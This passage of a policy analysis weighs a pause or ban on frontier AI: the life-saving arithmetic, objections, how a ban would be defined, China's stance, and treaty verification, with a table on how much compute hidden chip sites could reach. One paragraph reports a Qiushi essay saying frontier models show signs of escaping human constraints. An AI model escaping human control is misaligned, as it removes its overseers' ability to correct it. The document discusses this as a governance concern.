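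Suppose a one-year pause postpones medical advances that would save a million lives a year. With eight billion people alive, the pause would still save more lives, on average, than were lost to the delay if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than one in 8,000. Hubinger's estimate of the risk is hundreds of times higher than that, while David Sacks, who calls such warnings a hoax, would presumably put it near zero. But the calculation depends on how much the pause lowers the risk, and even a large risk would only be delayed if researchers learned nothing in that year.

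People disagree about whether researchers would learn enough during a halt. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favours slowing down but thinks researchers will need more powerful AI to make its successors safe, and a long halt would deprive them of it. Supporters of a halt can reply that developers still don't know how to make today's models reliably follow instructions, so researchers already have more than a year's work to do.

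A second objection is that rivals would keep developing their models. This objection is stronger against a long American halt than against a short delay. But Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat too if American companies stopped releasing better models for them to distil.

Defenders could also lose their advantage during a pause. If open-weight models are four months behind and the leading companies stop for six, attackers could be using freely downloadable models as good as the defenders' best for the last two months of the pause. The reply is that defenders could keep using existing models, and that a pause might give them time to fix their backlog of flaws, at least until open-weight models overtake theirs.

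### Where would a ban draw the line?

A ban on AI that surpasses human abilities needs a test for whether a model does. Models already outscore most virologists on written questions, yet experts who used one to plan demanding biological research still produced poor plans. A judge might find that the ban already applies if surpassing humans at one skill is enough, but might never apply it if a model has to surpass them at everything. OpenAI's proposed limits have the same problem.

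Congress could ban training runs above a certain amount of compute, but it would have to keep lowering the limit as training methods improved. Compute is an imprecise measure of danger, so supporters could set the limit well below the point of danger and accept that the ban would also cover some harmless and useful models.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, object to Amodei's approach. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a particular model will be, so approving models one by one could give companies a "stamp of approval" for continuing dangerous development. This is a serious objection to relying on tests alone. It supports a wide safety margin but does not show where a ban should begin.

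### What does China say?

In official statements, China accepts much of the danger but distrusts American plans for dealing with it. On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The agency was stating an intention, and a law on safety standards would not necessarily slow development.

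That month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay weakens the claim that only Western companies worry about loss of control, but it does not bind the government to any limit.

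The Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, called the plan in Amodei's September essay an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The suspicion has some basis. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China while the democracies slow down. Those controls would make an American slowdown safer for the United States, but they also give Beijing a reason to see the slowdown as a way of holding China back.

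The two governments have made one modest start. Amodei's second essay welcomes steps the White House took in September, around a Chinese state visit, to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network by mistake, officials could use the hotline to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. A hotline needs no inspections because neither side has to give anything up.

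### What would verification need?

A treaty limiting development would require each side to know where the other's large stocks of AI chips are, whether those chips are training a new model or running an existing one, and whether the other has any hidden sites.

Epoch AI's satellite-based estimates for Chinese data centres show that finding big sites is feasible. The limit determines how small a site inspectors must be able to find. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and the assumed rate for training in the table is 40 per cent of that.

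| Chips at a hidden site | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 81,000, as at Huawei's Horinger site | 36 days | About a year |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 79 years |

A treaty with a limit of 10^27 could therefore tolerate an undiscovered site of 10,000 chips for several years, while one with a limit of 10^26 could not. Such a site would need only about 15 megawatts of power, which many factories use, so satellites might miss it. Records of chip production and sales would help, but smuggling has already made the records for China unreliable.

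Verifying what the chips are used for is harder, because the same chips can train a model or run one for customers. Inspectors would need access to the data centre's records, or tamper-resistant hardware that reports how the chips are used without revealing the model. Work on better training methods is even harder to detect, since much of it consists of small experiments and ideas.

Within one country, evaluators embedded in companies could check research on self-improvement. Anthropic can give METR's staff laptops and wide access because it trusts them not to pass on what they learn. It would be very unlikely to do the same for Chinese inspectors, and a Chinese developer would be just as reluctant to admit Americans. A first international agreement would be easier to verify if it covered only very large training runs, but it would then leave out most research on self-improvement.
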